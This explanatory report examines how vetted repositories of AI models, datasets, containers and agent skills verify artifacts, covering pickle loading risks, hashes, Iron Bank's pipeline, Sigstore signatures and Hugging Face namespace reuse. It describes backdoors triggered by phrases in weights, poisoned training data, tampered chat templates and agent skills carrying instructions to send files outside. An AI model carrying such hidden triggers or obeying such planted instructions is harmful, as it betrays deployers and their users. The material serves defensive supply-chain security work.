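# Vetted repositories of AI models, data and tools: how they verify what they hold, and what verification can miss

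## What a vetted repository is and what it guards against

A vetted repository is a controlled store of AI models, datasets and software tools that someone has checked before an organisation takes them. Organisations use these repositories because few of them train their own models or write all their own tools. They download other people's work, which can contain malicious code, security flaws or unwanted behaviour.

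A vetted repository admits an artifact, meaning any file or bundle that goes into an AI system, only after stated checks, and its operators can withdraw it later. Artifacts include datasets, software packages, model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does), containers (programs packed with everything they need to run) and agent skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to perform a task). Artifacts that pass tend to get a label such as "verified", "trusted" or "safe". Each check can catch only certain kinds of problems, so what a deployer, the organisation that uses the artifact, can conclude from the label depends on which checks were run.

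Many open models reach users through a public hub, a site where anyone may publish artifacts. The main one is Hugging Face. In September 2026 it held more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. It had about 2.1 million models in January, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. They call manual review impractical and note that users add thousands of models a day. If each review took an hour, 3,000 new models would occupy 375 reviewers for an eight-hour day.

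Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December 2026, the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). US Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. Huang also says Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, so after the deal closes, the largest contributor would own the company that scans what it uploads.

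### What one team downloads

Suppose a team at an insurance company wants to summarise claims on its own servers with an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The model has one name and one page on the hub, but the team downloads a folder of files. Hugging Face also calls this folder a repository, in a narrower sense of the word, and *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) describes it as the common unit of reuse on the site.

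The weights take up nearly all the space in a model's folder. A configuration file records the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template, a small script, arranges each conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads. Some folders also contain loading code, which consists of Python files that build an architecture the standard libraries do not yet support. The packages used to run the model include a framework such as PyTorch to do the arithmetic, a library to read the folder, an inference server to answer requests, and the smaller packages on which those depend.

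The first danger comes at installation. In an attack called dependency confusion, someone publishes a public package under the same name as a company's internal one, and the installer fetches the public one. The next comes when the model is loaded. If the weights are in a format that permits code, an attacker's commands can run before the model produces any output. Code can also run if the user turns on a setting named `trust_remote_code`, which lets the library run the model folder's Python files with the user's own privileges. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code of this kind in 36,697 of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent. The insurance team could still easily encounter it, since 64.4 per cent of those custom models generate text, including DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model.

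Once the model is running, the less conspicuous files matter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a tampered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings break into pieces. A filter that looks for particular pieces may then miss them. A tampered chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for some purpose, can also change behaviour without altering the base model. The base weights may themselves hold behaviour that appears only when a claim contains a particular phrase. If the team later gives the model tools or skills, whoever wrote those can also influence what it does.

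### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Saving a model means turning an object in a program's memory into a string of bytes, which is called serialization. Loading the model reverses this and is called deserialization. Python's long-standing tool for both is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one permitted instruction is to call a named function with given arguments. This has legitimate uses, such as reassembling arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs system commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which code at the front of a model file deletes the files on the machine of any developer who loads it.

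A Safetensors file contains no instructions for a program to execute. It has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, a format for running models locally, also stores numbers as plain data, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) classes both as weight-only formats. That description fits GGUF less well, because a GGUF file also holds metadata and usually the chat template, which is a script that a team accepts along with the weights.

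PyTorch offers a middle option. It saves models as pickles inside a ZIP archive, but the setting `weights_only=True` loads them through a restricted loader that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple types and blocks imports of other code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, object that this moves the problem elsewhere, because weights alone do not make a working model. The user still needs code for the architecture, and code from an unknown author brings back the risk that the setting removed. Safetensors has the same limit.

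Plain-text model formats can also be unsafe. The framework Keras describes a model's structure in JSON, a text format, and its "safe mode" is on by default. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a JSON file that named Python's function for running system commands as though it were a layer of the model, and Keras imported the function and ran it during loading. They found six vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. The maintainers have since fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code", and the researchers similarly conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it. ONNX restricts a model to a limited set of predefined operations, which gives attackers fewer options but also limits developers.

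The name of a setting still sways people. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading somebody else's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code shown had safe mode switched on. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, but the effect was large.

### What a hash settles

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 takes any number of bytes and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing a single weight yields an entirely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has published a way to construct two files that share one. If the insurance team records the hash when someone checks the model and computes it again before each use, a match means that the bytes have not changed.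 This practice, called pinning, fixes the exact version of an artifact so that later changes at the source do not reach the user.

A matching hash shows only that a file is identical to the one used to compute the reference value. It doesn't show that the file is safe or well made, since a malicious file also has a hash. If the reference value is on the same page as the download, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the value too. This is one reason publishers add a signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved exactly these bytes. The match also covers only the files that the team hashed, so a team that pins the weights but forgets the tokenizer, template and adapter leaves open several of the routes described above.

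### Who may publish and who checks

Anyone with an account can publish on a public hub, and any checks on uploads run automatically. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented automated scanning of uploads.

In a curated catalogue, maintainers choose what goes in. Developers propose entries for PyTorch Hub's official list, which the PyTorch team maintains. Siddiq and colleagues counted 26 model repositories there, few enough for people to read through, compared with more than two million on Hugging Face. But maintainers can choose an entry without inspecting it for malice, and PyTorch Hub runs no automated security scan. The command that fetches a listed model will also fetch and run code from any public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub if the user supplies the address.

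A package proxy is an internal server that fetches artifacts published by outsiders, keeps copies and serves them to users inside the organisation. It gives the organisation one place to log, block and pin downloads. Whether anyone checks the contents depends on the rules staff set, and a proxy without rules passes on whatever the outside source holds. Siddiq and colleagues list proxies, along with mirrors and caches, among the places where an attacker could replace a clean model with a malicious one without changing the original.

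The operator of a hardened repository takes responsibility for its contents. Only the operator's staff and build systems can publish. They inspect each artifact, may rebuild software from source code instead of copying the finished package, sign the result, and replace it when someone discovers a flaw. Commercial products can blur the distinction between a hardened repository and one that only restricts access. For instance, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Hugging Face sells companies private versions of its hub. A private hub lets a company decide who may upload, but the company learns little about the files unless it adds its own checks.

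### Six classes of threat

Cisco, which sells security products, divides supply-chain threats into 22 types in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). Six broader classes are enough to tell the checks apart, because each class needs a different kind of detection. One class is code that runs on loading, including malicious loading scripts, which became notorious through the pickle file format.

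In impersonation or substitution, the user gets a different artifact from the one they intended to get. An attacker can copy a respected model, add a payload and publish the result as an improved version. With a stolen password or access token, the attacker can upload to the respected developer's own page, where the download counts and badges are real. The third route described by Siddiq and colleagues is to tamper with the file on its way to the user.

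Weights can contain hidden behaviour without any malicious code. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and it is stored in the same sort of numbers as everything else the model has learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which presents such an attack, argues that safetensors and the usual scanners deal only with what happens at load time, and that a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other capability until its trigger appears. The first claim follows from how the formats work, but the second is much stronger and can be tested with experiments and theory. Besides giving wrong answers, doctored models can steal the private data on which a customer later trains them, as in work by Feng and Tramèr (2024) that the paper cites.

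Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is hard for a repository to guard against because the file being checked contains only text or images, and the damage appears later, in the model trained on it. A team that downloads the finished model may never handle the poisoned data.

Malicious tools and instructions have become a more pressing threat as models act as agents. A skill can contain a harmful script, which a code scanner might recognise, or a paragraph of ordinary English telling the agent to send files to an outside address. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* adds plug-ins, browser extensions and tool manifests (the files that describe a tool to the agent) as routes of attack.

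The last class consists of components made without bad intent that have known flaws. Versions of Keras before 3.9, for example, had a loader that would run an attacker's command. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of 3.9, several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. Pinning a version makes this worse if nobody updates the pin, because it blocks repairs as well as an attacker's changes.

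The table pairs each class with checks that could in principle catch it. A static scanner inspects a file without running it, while a runtime scanner loads and runs the model in isolation and monitors its effects on the system. A provenance record is a signed statement of who made an artifact, how, and from what. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of an artifact's components.

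| Threat | Checks that could catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Static or runtime scanner; ban on formats that permit code | Methods for which the scanner has no rule; code that stays dormant during the test |
| Impersonation or substitution | Comparison with a pinned hash; signature; check on the publisher's identity | Files uploaded from a hijacked account or signed with a stolen key |
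| Hidden behaviour in weights | Tests of the model's behaviour; analysis of its internals | Triggers that no tester tries |
| Poisoned data | Provenance record; search for anomalous examples; tests of the trained model | Planted examples that look ordinary |
| Malicious tools or instructions | Review of scripts and text; limits on what the agent may do | Instructions that the tool fetches after the review |
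| Honest components with known flaws | SBOM compared with public lists of vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has reported |

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence shows how often these checks succeed in practice. Repository operators publish what they promise to check, but seldom how often the checks fail. Cryptography gives much firmer guarantees about narrower facts, such as which key signed which bytes, provided that the key stayed secret.

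Scans of public hubs show how much recognisable malware is in circulation. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 145,000 that users had uploaded in the spring of 2026. Such counts are best read as minimums, because they leave out any malware the scanner missed. In controlled tests, researchers know which files are malicious, so they can calculate true error rates, but only for the attacks they thought to include. Theory can also cover attacks that nobody has built yet, and can show that some backdoors would escape any efficient test. However, the proofs rest on assumptions, and the models in them may differ from the ones people download.

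Case reports record what real attackers did and how victims found out, but they can't show how often attacks happen, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Studies of deployers come closest to answering the insurance team's question of whether taking models from a vetted source leads to fewer incidents, but they are difficult to interpret. A company that vets its models is probably careful about passwords and updates too, so a difference in incidents between it and a careless company could come from any of those habits.

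## What existing repositories say they check

Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's repository of hardened containers, publishes its rules, its build process and many of its findings, so outsiders can follow a container from submission to retirement. A hardened container is one from which engineers have removed unneeded programs and privileges that an attacker could use. Iron Bank offers more than 1,000 containers for free, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and software companies and open-source projects contribute many of them. The documents describe the intended procedure, so they can't show how many harmful containers get past it.

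### From submission to build

A company that wants to contribute an inference server to Iron Bank fills in a form. Iron Bank's staff then prioritise the request and create a project for it on their code-hosting site. The checklist in Iron Bank's *Getting Started* asks for a Dockerfile, which is a list of instructions for assembling the container. The company does not normally upload a finished container. It also supplies a licence, a user guide and a manifest that gives the address and hash of each outside file the build will download. If the product is commercial and has an open-source version, the company must submit that version too.

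The Dockerfile must start from a base image that Iron Bank has already hardened, usually a small operating system, sometimes with a programming language installed. Each new container inherits that hardening, and the contributor is responsible only for what the container adds. The program must also run without administrator privileges unless the contributor can justify an exception.

Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* describes an automated build process. The pipeline first downloads the files in the manifest and compares their hashes with the listed values. It then builds the container offline, and the build fails if any instruction tries to reach the internet. If the build had internet access, a Dockerfile could fetch a script partway through and leave no record of its contents. However, the contributor supplies the hashes, so a match shows only that the pipeline received the file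 the contributor meant to include.

Iron Bank assembles its containers but does not necessarily build everything in them from source. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Container Hardening Process Guide* (2022) allowed contributors to include precompiled programs, as long as the pipeline downloaded them and the contributor supplied the Dockerfile. The offline build can also reach Python, Go, Node.js and Ruby packages through proxies for the public package sites. An inference server written in Python could get many of its components this way.

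The software company Red Hat (2026) states the same limit for its Hummingbird containers. Its systems build every container twice to confirm that the results are identical, but they don't rebuild the packages inside.

### What the scanners look for

Once the container is built, two commercial scanners, Anchore and Twistlock, compare its contents with public lists of known vulnerabilities. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for known malware, using a database that its maintainers update daily. OpenSCAP compares the container's settings with the Defense Department's security guide for Red Hat's version of Linux, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys that a developer left in by mistake. The pipeline also produces a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of the software components in the container.

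These tools mostly find problems that somebody has already described. Iron Bank does no static code analysis, which searches a program's own code for errors. DISA expected that analysis to happen before the application went into a container. An unreported flaw or a malicious function written for one particular program could therefore pass every scan.

The staff also say they build and scan containers without running or testing them. The pipeline documentation does list an optional test that starts the container and compares a command's output with the expected result. This test can show that the inference server works, but it isn't designed to detect whether the server also sends data to an unknown party.

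Some of the checks can't block a container. Mistakes in the Dockerfile only produce warnings, and Iron Bank describes its dependency scan as "currently non-blocking". A later step, which lists vulnerabilities that nobody has justified or reviewed, is also for information only.

### Justifications, deadlines and scores

Vulnerability scanners often raise false alarms, and they don't determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a particular program. Contributors therefore write a justification for each finding, and engineers on Iron Bank's hardening team review it. In one real example from Iron Bank's *Justifications*, a scanner had reported a flaw in a package for the Rust programming language, but the container used a JavaScript package. In another, the flaw affected SSH servers, but the program didn't run one.

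A contributor can also use a justification to confirm that a flaw is real. The backup program Velero contained a component built with an outdated version of the Go language. A fixed version of Go was available, but the component's developers had not yet released an update that used it. The contributor recorded the finding as a true positive and explained the delay.

Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets deadlines by severity:

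| Severity | Justify within | Fix or mitigate within | Number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No figure given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No figure given |

A container that fails the criteria is labeled "non-compliant" but stays in the store. According to Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs Update*, new versions also become available immediately, before contributors have justified all the findings. The *Getting Started* checklist includes a review of every justification before publication, but Iron Bank's overview exempts containers outside Big Bang, a software bundle the department maintains for running applications. Users therefore can't assume that a person has reviewed all of a container's findings just because Iron Bank offers it.

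Iron Bank also gives each container a risk score, the *Overall Risk Assessment*, in which open vulnerabilities carry a weight of 90 out of 100. The vulnerability part of the score starts at 100 points and loses some for each open finding. Successful pipeline runs and the use of a tool that updates components automatically each carry a weight of 5. No part of the score depends on who wrote the software or on what it does when it runs.

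Under DISA's 2022 guide, an official could reject a container, approve it outright, or approve it with its current mitigations or for a limited time. Iron Bank has since dropped approvals. Users found the approval labels confusing, and a container could stay approved while new findings piled up unreviewed. Iron Bank's *Findings Verified* describes the replacement, the percentage of findings that staff have reviewed by hand. The staff warn that a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the container is good. A container with no findings scores 100 per cent, so the inference server would too if it had no known vulnerabilities but contained a malicious function that no scanner recognised.

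Contributors can make the checks sound stricter than the published criteria. CIRI, a research institute at the University of Illinois, published an account of one program's passage through Iron Bank. The developer's president said that the team had to eliminate the issues found in testing before the containers could be marked compliant. That may well be what happened to this program, but under the published criteria a container is compliant if its known flaws are within set limits, which allow a critical finding and several high ones.

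### Signing, monitoring and retirement

After the final review, staff merge the project into its main branch. The pipeline then signs the container and its SBOM, publishes them, and attaches a record of the findings.

Iron Bank continues to monitor containers after publication, currently every 12 hours by its own account, and its pipeline rebuilds them daily with updated operating-system packages. One public Iron Bank ticket, *chore(findings): security-compass/sd-elements/mod_wsgi*, reports 130 new findings in a container that connects a web server to Python programs. The first is a medium-severity flaw with an estimated 0.5 per cent chance of exploitation, and the next row lists the same flaw again. Someone still has to read a long list of findings, even though it may contain duplicates and flaws that attackers are unlikely to use.

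Until March 2025, Iron Bank stopped scanning an old version of a container once its contributor moved to a new one, according to *Re-Scanning Old Image Tags*. The pipeline now rescans every container used in the latest three releases of Big Bang, and the staff plan to add others. A team that has pinned an old version may still see findings that date from the day the contributor switched to a newer one.

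Iron Bank eventually removes neglected containers from its catalogue. Under its *End of Life and Archive Policy*, a project becomes inactive after 90 days of unrepaired pipeline failures and abandoned after 180, and staff archive it 14 days later. The process also starts if a project goes six months without an update or without any users, and its maintainers then have 60 days to respond.

Archiving hides a container from the public, but existing users can still download it, because some of them can't move to a newer version. Contributors no longer have to justify an archived container's findings. The archive policy covers neglected containers but doesn't set out what staff would do about one found to be malicious.

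Iron Bank's staff acknowledge that parts of their process are manual and take considerable effort. They also acknowledge that accepting a container into the store does not give it authority to operate, which is the formal decision that a system may run on a defence network. Each programme has to obtain that authority for its own system, and it can use Iron Bank's scan results as evidence. The organisation that runs the container remains responsible for deciding whether it is acceptable.

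### "Vetted" or "hardened"

Camdon Theory's *Iron Bank*, an essay on a personal website about the department's software programmes, objects to the word "hardened" and suggests that "vetted" is probably better. But "vetted" leaves unclear who or what does the vetting (the pipeline or the staff who admit contributors) and what is vetted (the authors, the contributor, the program or the finished container).

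According to Iron Bank's documents, software checks the container for known flaws, and people read some of the explanations for those flaws. The *Getting Started* checklist doesn't include a background check on the people who wrote the software inside. The term "hardened" is partly accurate, since contributors must use a hardened base and avoid administrator privileges. But it covers little of the application itself, which Iron Bank expects the contributor to secure.

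The same writer still thinks the store is worth having. Camdon Theory's *Value of Trusted Sources* describes an attempt around 2019 to install Angr, a program analysis tool, from the public container site Docker Hub. The container's page had the same name and description as the project's code page on GitHub, but the instructions for building the container were in a different GitHub project that the Docker Hub page didn't mention. Nobody had acted maliciously, but a user couldn't tell where the container had come from.

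In Iron Bank, each container has a Dockerfile in a known place, and every file copied in has a recorded hash. The essay acknowledges that these files may be "binary blobs", but the hash ensures that they are the same each time. If a server sent a clean file to almost everyone and a malicious one to a chosen target, the malicious file would fail the hash check. Some malicious scripts reach only one visitor in 10,000 or even 100,000, and an attacker could similarly single out requests from the Defense Department. The essay calls the protection from hash checks a much weaker guarantee than securing the whole supply chain, which seems fair.

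### What carries over to models

Much of this procedure would work for AI, though rebuilding is much harder to adapt. A repository could require a manifest with a hash for every file in a model's folder, including the tokenizer and chat template. It could also download the files in isolation, scan the accompanying software, set deadlines for repairs and sign the result.

Iron Bank supports reproducible builds, in which the same instructions and inputs always give a container with the same hash. Iron Bank's *Reproducible Builds* points out that an auditor can then copy the pipeline, build the container independently and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the auditor doesn't have to trust Iron Bank's machines. Contributors have to opt in and avoid steps whose output varies, such as recording the current time.

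The equivalent for weights would be to train the model again. Most developers who release weights don't release all the training data, and few repositories could afford to train a large model even if they had the data. The retrained model would probably also have a different hash. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The processors used in training may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small differences build up over many steps. If the hashes differed, an auditor would not know whether the cause was rounding or tampering.

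Iron Bank also accepts finished containers from approved vendors through its *Verified Publisher Program*. The pipeline scans and scores these containers but does not build them. The programme is still an invitation-only trial, and vendors are told not to submit source code. Under DISA's 2022 guide, finished containers were not accepted. A repository of weights would nearly always have to accept finished files in the same way. It could establish who supplied a file and what the scanners reported, but it could not check how the publisher had made it.

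Iron Bank's vulnerability process also depends on a public list of flaws, in which its scanners can look up a package and version to find a description of the flaw and its severity. The usual remedy is a newer version. No list of comparable scope covers harmful behaviours in particular sets of model weights, and a repository that found such a behaviour might have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

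Iron Bank's rules also make it hard to use for weights. They limit containers to 20 gigabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. They also exclude containers that only carry files from one place to another. The company in the example could contribute its inference server, but its customers would have to get a large model elsewhere.

### How AI catalogues compare

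Some AI catalogues do little more than help people find things. The European Union's AI-on-Demand platform lets users browse datasets, software and trained models, but according to the European Commission, it does not host all of them. When a catalogue links to a file on someone else's server, the server's owner can change the file after the catalogue lists it. A recorded hash would reveal the change, but the catalogue's operator could not prevent it or remove the file.

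A place on PyTorch Hub's official list is evidence that the PyTorch team thought the model worth including. The listing gives less information about safety than Iron Bank's record of findings, even though a person chose the model.

Sabane and Bissyande's *AI4DVault* proposes the most ambitious design, a registry for AI projects in developing countries, where security staff are scarce and internet connections can be unreliable. The registry, which is not yet fully built, would store each model or dataset under its own hash, so nobody could overwrite an old version unnoticed. It would keep a signed history of the data, software and changes behind each artifact, and users could check signatures offline. Especially sensitive operations could require approval from several people.

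The planned scanner would flag pickle files, known vulnerabilities in a model's dependencies, and configurations open to published attacks. These checks would catch many careless mistakes and some deliberate attacks, but they would not detect a new backdoor in a safetensors file from a properly identified publisher.

The signed history is meant to help with that problem by recording how the model was made. But Sabane and Bissyande acknowledge that training, unlike an ordinary software build, is neither fully scripted nor deterministic, which makes the history harder to verify. If a publisher lies about its training data, the registry can show that the publisher made the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

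Commercial suppliers also sell or distribute hardened containers, which an AI team might use to run its models. Docker, a container company, says it scans the containers it makes for government use against a security checklist each time it builds them, and supplies signed results. Docker says no official checklist exists for containers, so it adapted its own from the government's general guide for operating systems. In an example Docker publishes, a container passed 91 of 198 checks and the other 107 did not apply. Docker also promises "near-zero known CVEs" (publicly listed vulnerabilities).

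| Store | What it admits | What happens before release | What a listing tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Bank, standard route | Instructions and listed files | Offline build; scans for known flaws; human review of some findings | How Iron Bank assembled the container, and its known flaws |
| Iron Bank, Verified Publisher | Finished containers from approved vendors | Scans and scoring, with no rebuild | Who supplied the container, and its known flaws |
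| Docker's hardened containers | Containers that Docker builds | Docker's own checklist; scans for vulnerabilities, viruses and leaked passwords | Docker's signed results |
| PyTorch Hub's official list | Models that developers propose | Selection by the PyTorch team; no automated security scan | That the maintainers chose the model |
| AI4DVault (unfinished design) | Models and datasets | Planned checks of signatures, history, file format and dependencies | Who signed the artifact, and what they stated about its origin |

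None of the five rows includes a test of how a model answers questions. This is unsurprising for containers, but the insurance team in the earlier example would care most about a model's answers.

### What eight governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. It revised the guidance in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for organisations that build AI systems and those that buy or download them.

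The agencies ask each organisation to keep a registry of specific model versions that it has verified, tested and approved. Every new version has to go through the process again. The insurance team would therefore approve a particular set of files, not just a model's name. It would have to review the files again if the chat template changed, even if the weights stayed the same.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) recommends quarantining outside data first. The organisation stores the data on an isolated system, runs automated tests for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only after it has met a basic level of security. This section and another on performance testing were added in March. Even when the tests are poor, isolation limits the damage from a file that attacks the computer reading it, but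 it does not help with poisoned examples that pass the tests.

The agencies also recommend reputable suppliers, file formats that can't run code, and lists of a model's components and training sources. They caution that hashes and signatures can't detect changes made before publication, and that using a reputable source lowers the risk without removing it.

Performance testing goes further than anything in Iron Bank's published process. Organisations should test a model before use and at intervals afterwards, and investigate if it behaves unexpectedly. They also have to protect the reference data, because comparing results with poisoned data is useless. But ordinary performance tests would be more likely to catch a damaged model than a backdoored one, which performs normally until its trigger appears.

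Two of the recommendations are harder to carry out than they look. The agencies suggest that developers release a model's components and build instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and check it against a hash. This works for containers, but retraining a model is expensive, and rounding differences can prevent the result from matching the hash. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of the guidance, also suggests pruning, compressing or further training a model to disrupt hidden malware. Each of these changes the weights, so the publisher's hash and signature no longer match. The organisation would have to test the altered model again and sign it as its own.

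The guidance sets no pass mark for a model and no minimum number of tests, and organisations choose their measures based on their own assessment of risk. The agencies also warn that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, and advise users to assess the tools before relying on them. To assess a malware scanner, the insurance team would need a collection of models it already knew to be clean or malicious, which few insurers are likely to have.

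## What signatures and provenance records prove

*Caleta* (2026), a paper on a tool for running language models locally, points out that a hash check is only as trustworthy as the source of the recorded hash. A signature adds evidence of who approved the file, and a provenance record adds a signed account of how the file was made. To forge either, an attacker must break the cryptography or steal a key or account.

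### Signing a folder of five files

Suppose the insurance team's model consists of four weight files of 5 gigabytes each and a small tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign such a folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains the standard. The publisher's software hashes each of the five files, lists the hashes and file names in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The signature covers less than a kilobyte of text, but it protects all 20 gigabytes through the hashes.

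To verify the model, the team's computer uses the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, to confirm that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the five downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest.

If an attacker changes one byte of the tokenizer, the four weight files still match their hashes but the tokenizer doesn't, so verification fails. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the publisher's signature is no longer valid. But the attacker could then sign the altered manifest with a different key. The hashes and the signature would all check out, and the team would notice only if it had decided in advance whose signature to expect. For this reason, users of OpenSSF's verification command supply the expected signer's identity when they check a Sigstore signature.

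Suppose someone poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model. All five hashes match, and the signature is valid and comes from the right signer. Verification correctly succeeds because these are the files the publisher approved.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves harmless weights unchanged, alters the code and metadata around them, and uploads the bundle again. A signature on the weights alone would not catch this attack. OpenSSF's signature format can cover the whole folder as a unit, including configuration files and templates.

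### Who holds the key

A publisher who uses the same private key for years has to guard it for years, and a thief can sign files with it until somebody notices. Sigstore, the signing service that OpenSSF recommends, avoids this by using each key once. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, explain how it works for models:

1. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
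2. The publisher's computer generates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate expires quickly, for example after 10 minutes.
4. The computer signs the model's hashes with the private key, which it never needs again.
5. Sigstore's public log records the signature and the certificate, and returns proof that it has done so.

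The log is a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. A change to any entry would change this top hash. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, or about 30 hashes for a billion entries. The publisher stores this proof with the model, so users can check it offline.

Because the log is public, users can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, and publishers can look for signatures they didn't make. The log can't stop an attacker who takes over the publisher's Google account from obtaining a valid signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the log to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for website certificates that grew out of the 2011 hack of the certificate company DigiNotar. Both kinds of log expose misuse after the fact, and only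 if someone reads them. If the publisher notices a false entry a week after the account is stolen, that does little to help a deployer who installed the model an hour after the theft.

The signature also doesn't record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a package signed through Sigstore and uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. To show that a file passed its checks, a vetted repository has to add its own signature, as Iron Bank's pipeline does.

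### When a name changes hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name followed by the model's name. In 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that outsiders could take over abandoned account names. After an owner deletes an account, somebody else can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still requests that address then downloads the new owner's files.

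A similar problem can arise when a model moves to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but according to SC Media, the redirect stops if the old account is deleted and someone else registers its username and uploads a model with the same name. Downloads may keep working throughout, so users have little reason to suspect a change.

The researchers found such orphaned models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They re-registered some of the names and gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure, according to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and warned that any organisation that fetches models by name alone remains exposed.

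OODA Loop relays advice to pin each model to a specific commit (a saved version with its own identifier) and to keep a copy in a trusted place. The identifier depends on the contents, so a new owner can't attach it to different files. If the new owner replaced the original files, the pinned download would fail, which is inconvenient but keeps the user from loading the replacements.

Signatures would also help, as long as the new owner of an account name can't inherit the old owner's signing identity. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities itself, since they already have to log in to upload. But if the hub's certificates held only the account name, whoever took over an abandoned name could sign as its previous owner. The hub could prevent this by never reissuing names, or by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

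### How many models carry signatures

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The model hub Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on automatic signing. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, says in the podcast interview *Signing the Future* (OpenSSF, 2026) that Kaggle's upload software creates the signature and Kaggle's servers check it. OpenSSF adds that access controls limit who may sign on behalf of an organisation.

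The situation on Hugging Face is worse, though the figures are old. Publishers there can sign their commits with long-lived keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of models used this method. They cite two studies from 2023 and 2024, one of which, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), also covered Python packages, Java packages and containers. Nobody appears to have published a newer count for the whole hub, and the share could have changed a lot since.

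Ordinary programmers sign more often, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion code commits. Nearly 99 per cent of the signed commits used PGP, an older system in which people manage their own keys. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python packages, stopped supporting PGP signatures in 2023 because few publishers used them and users could not verify many of them.

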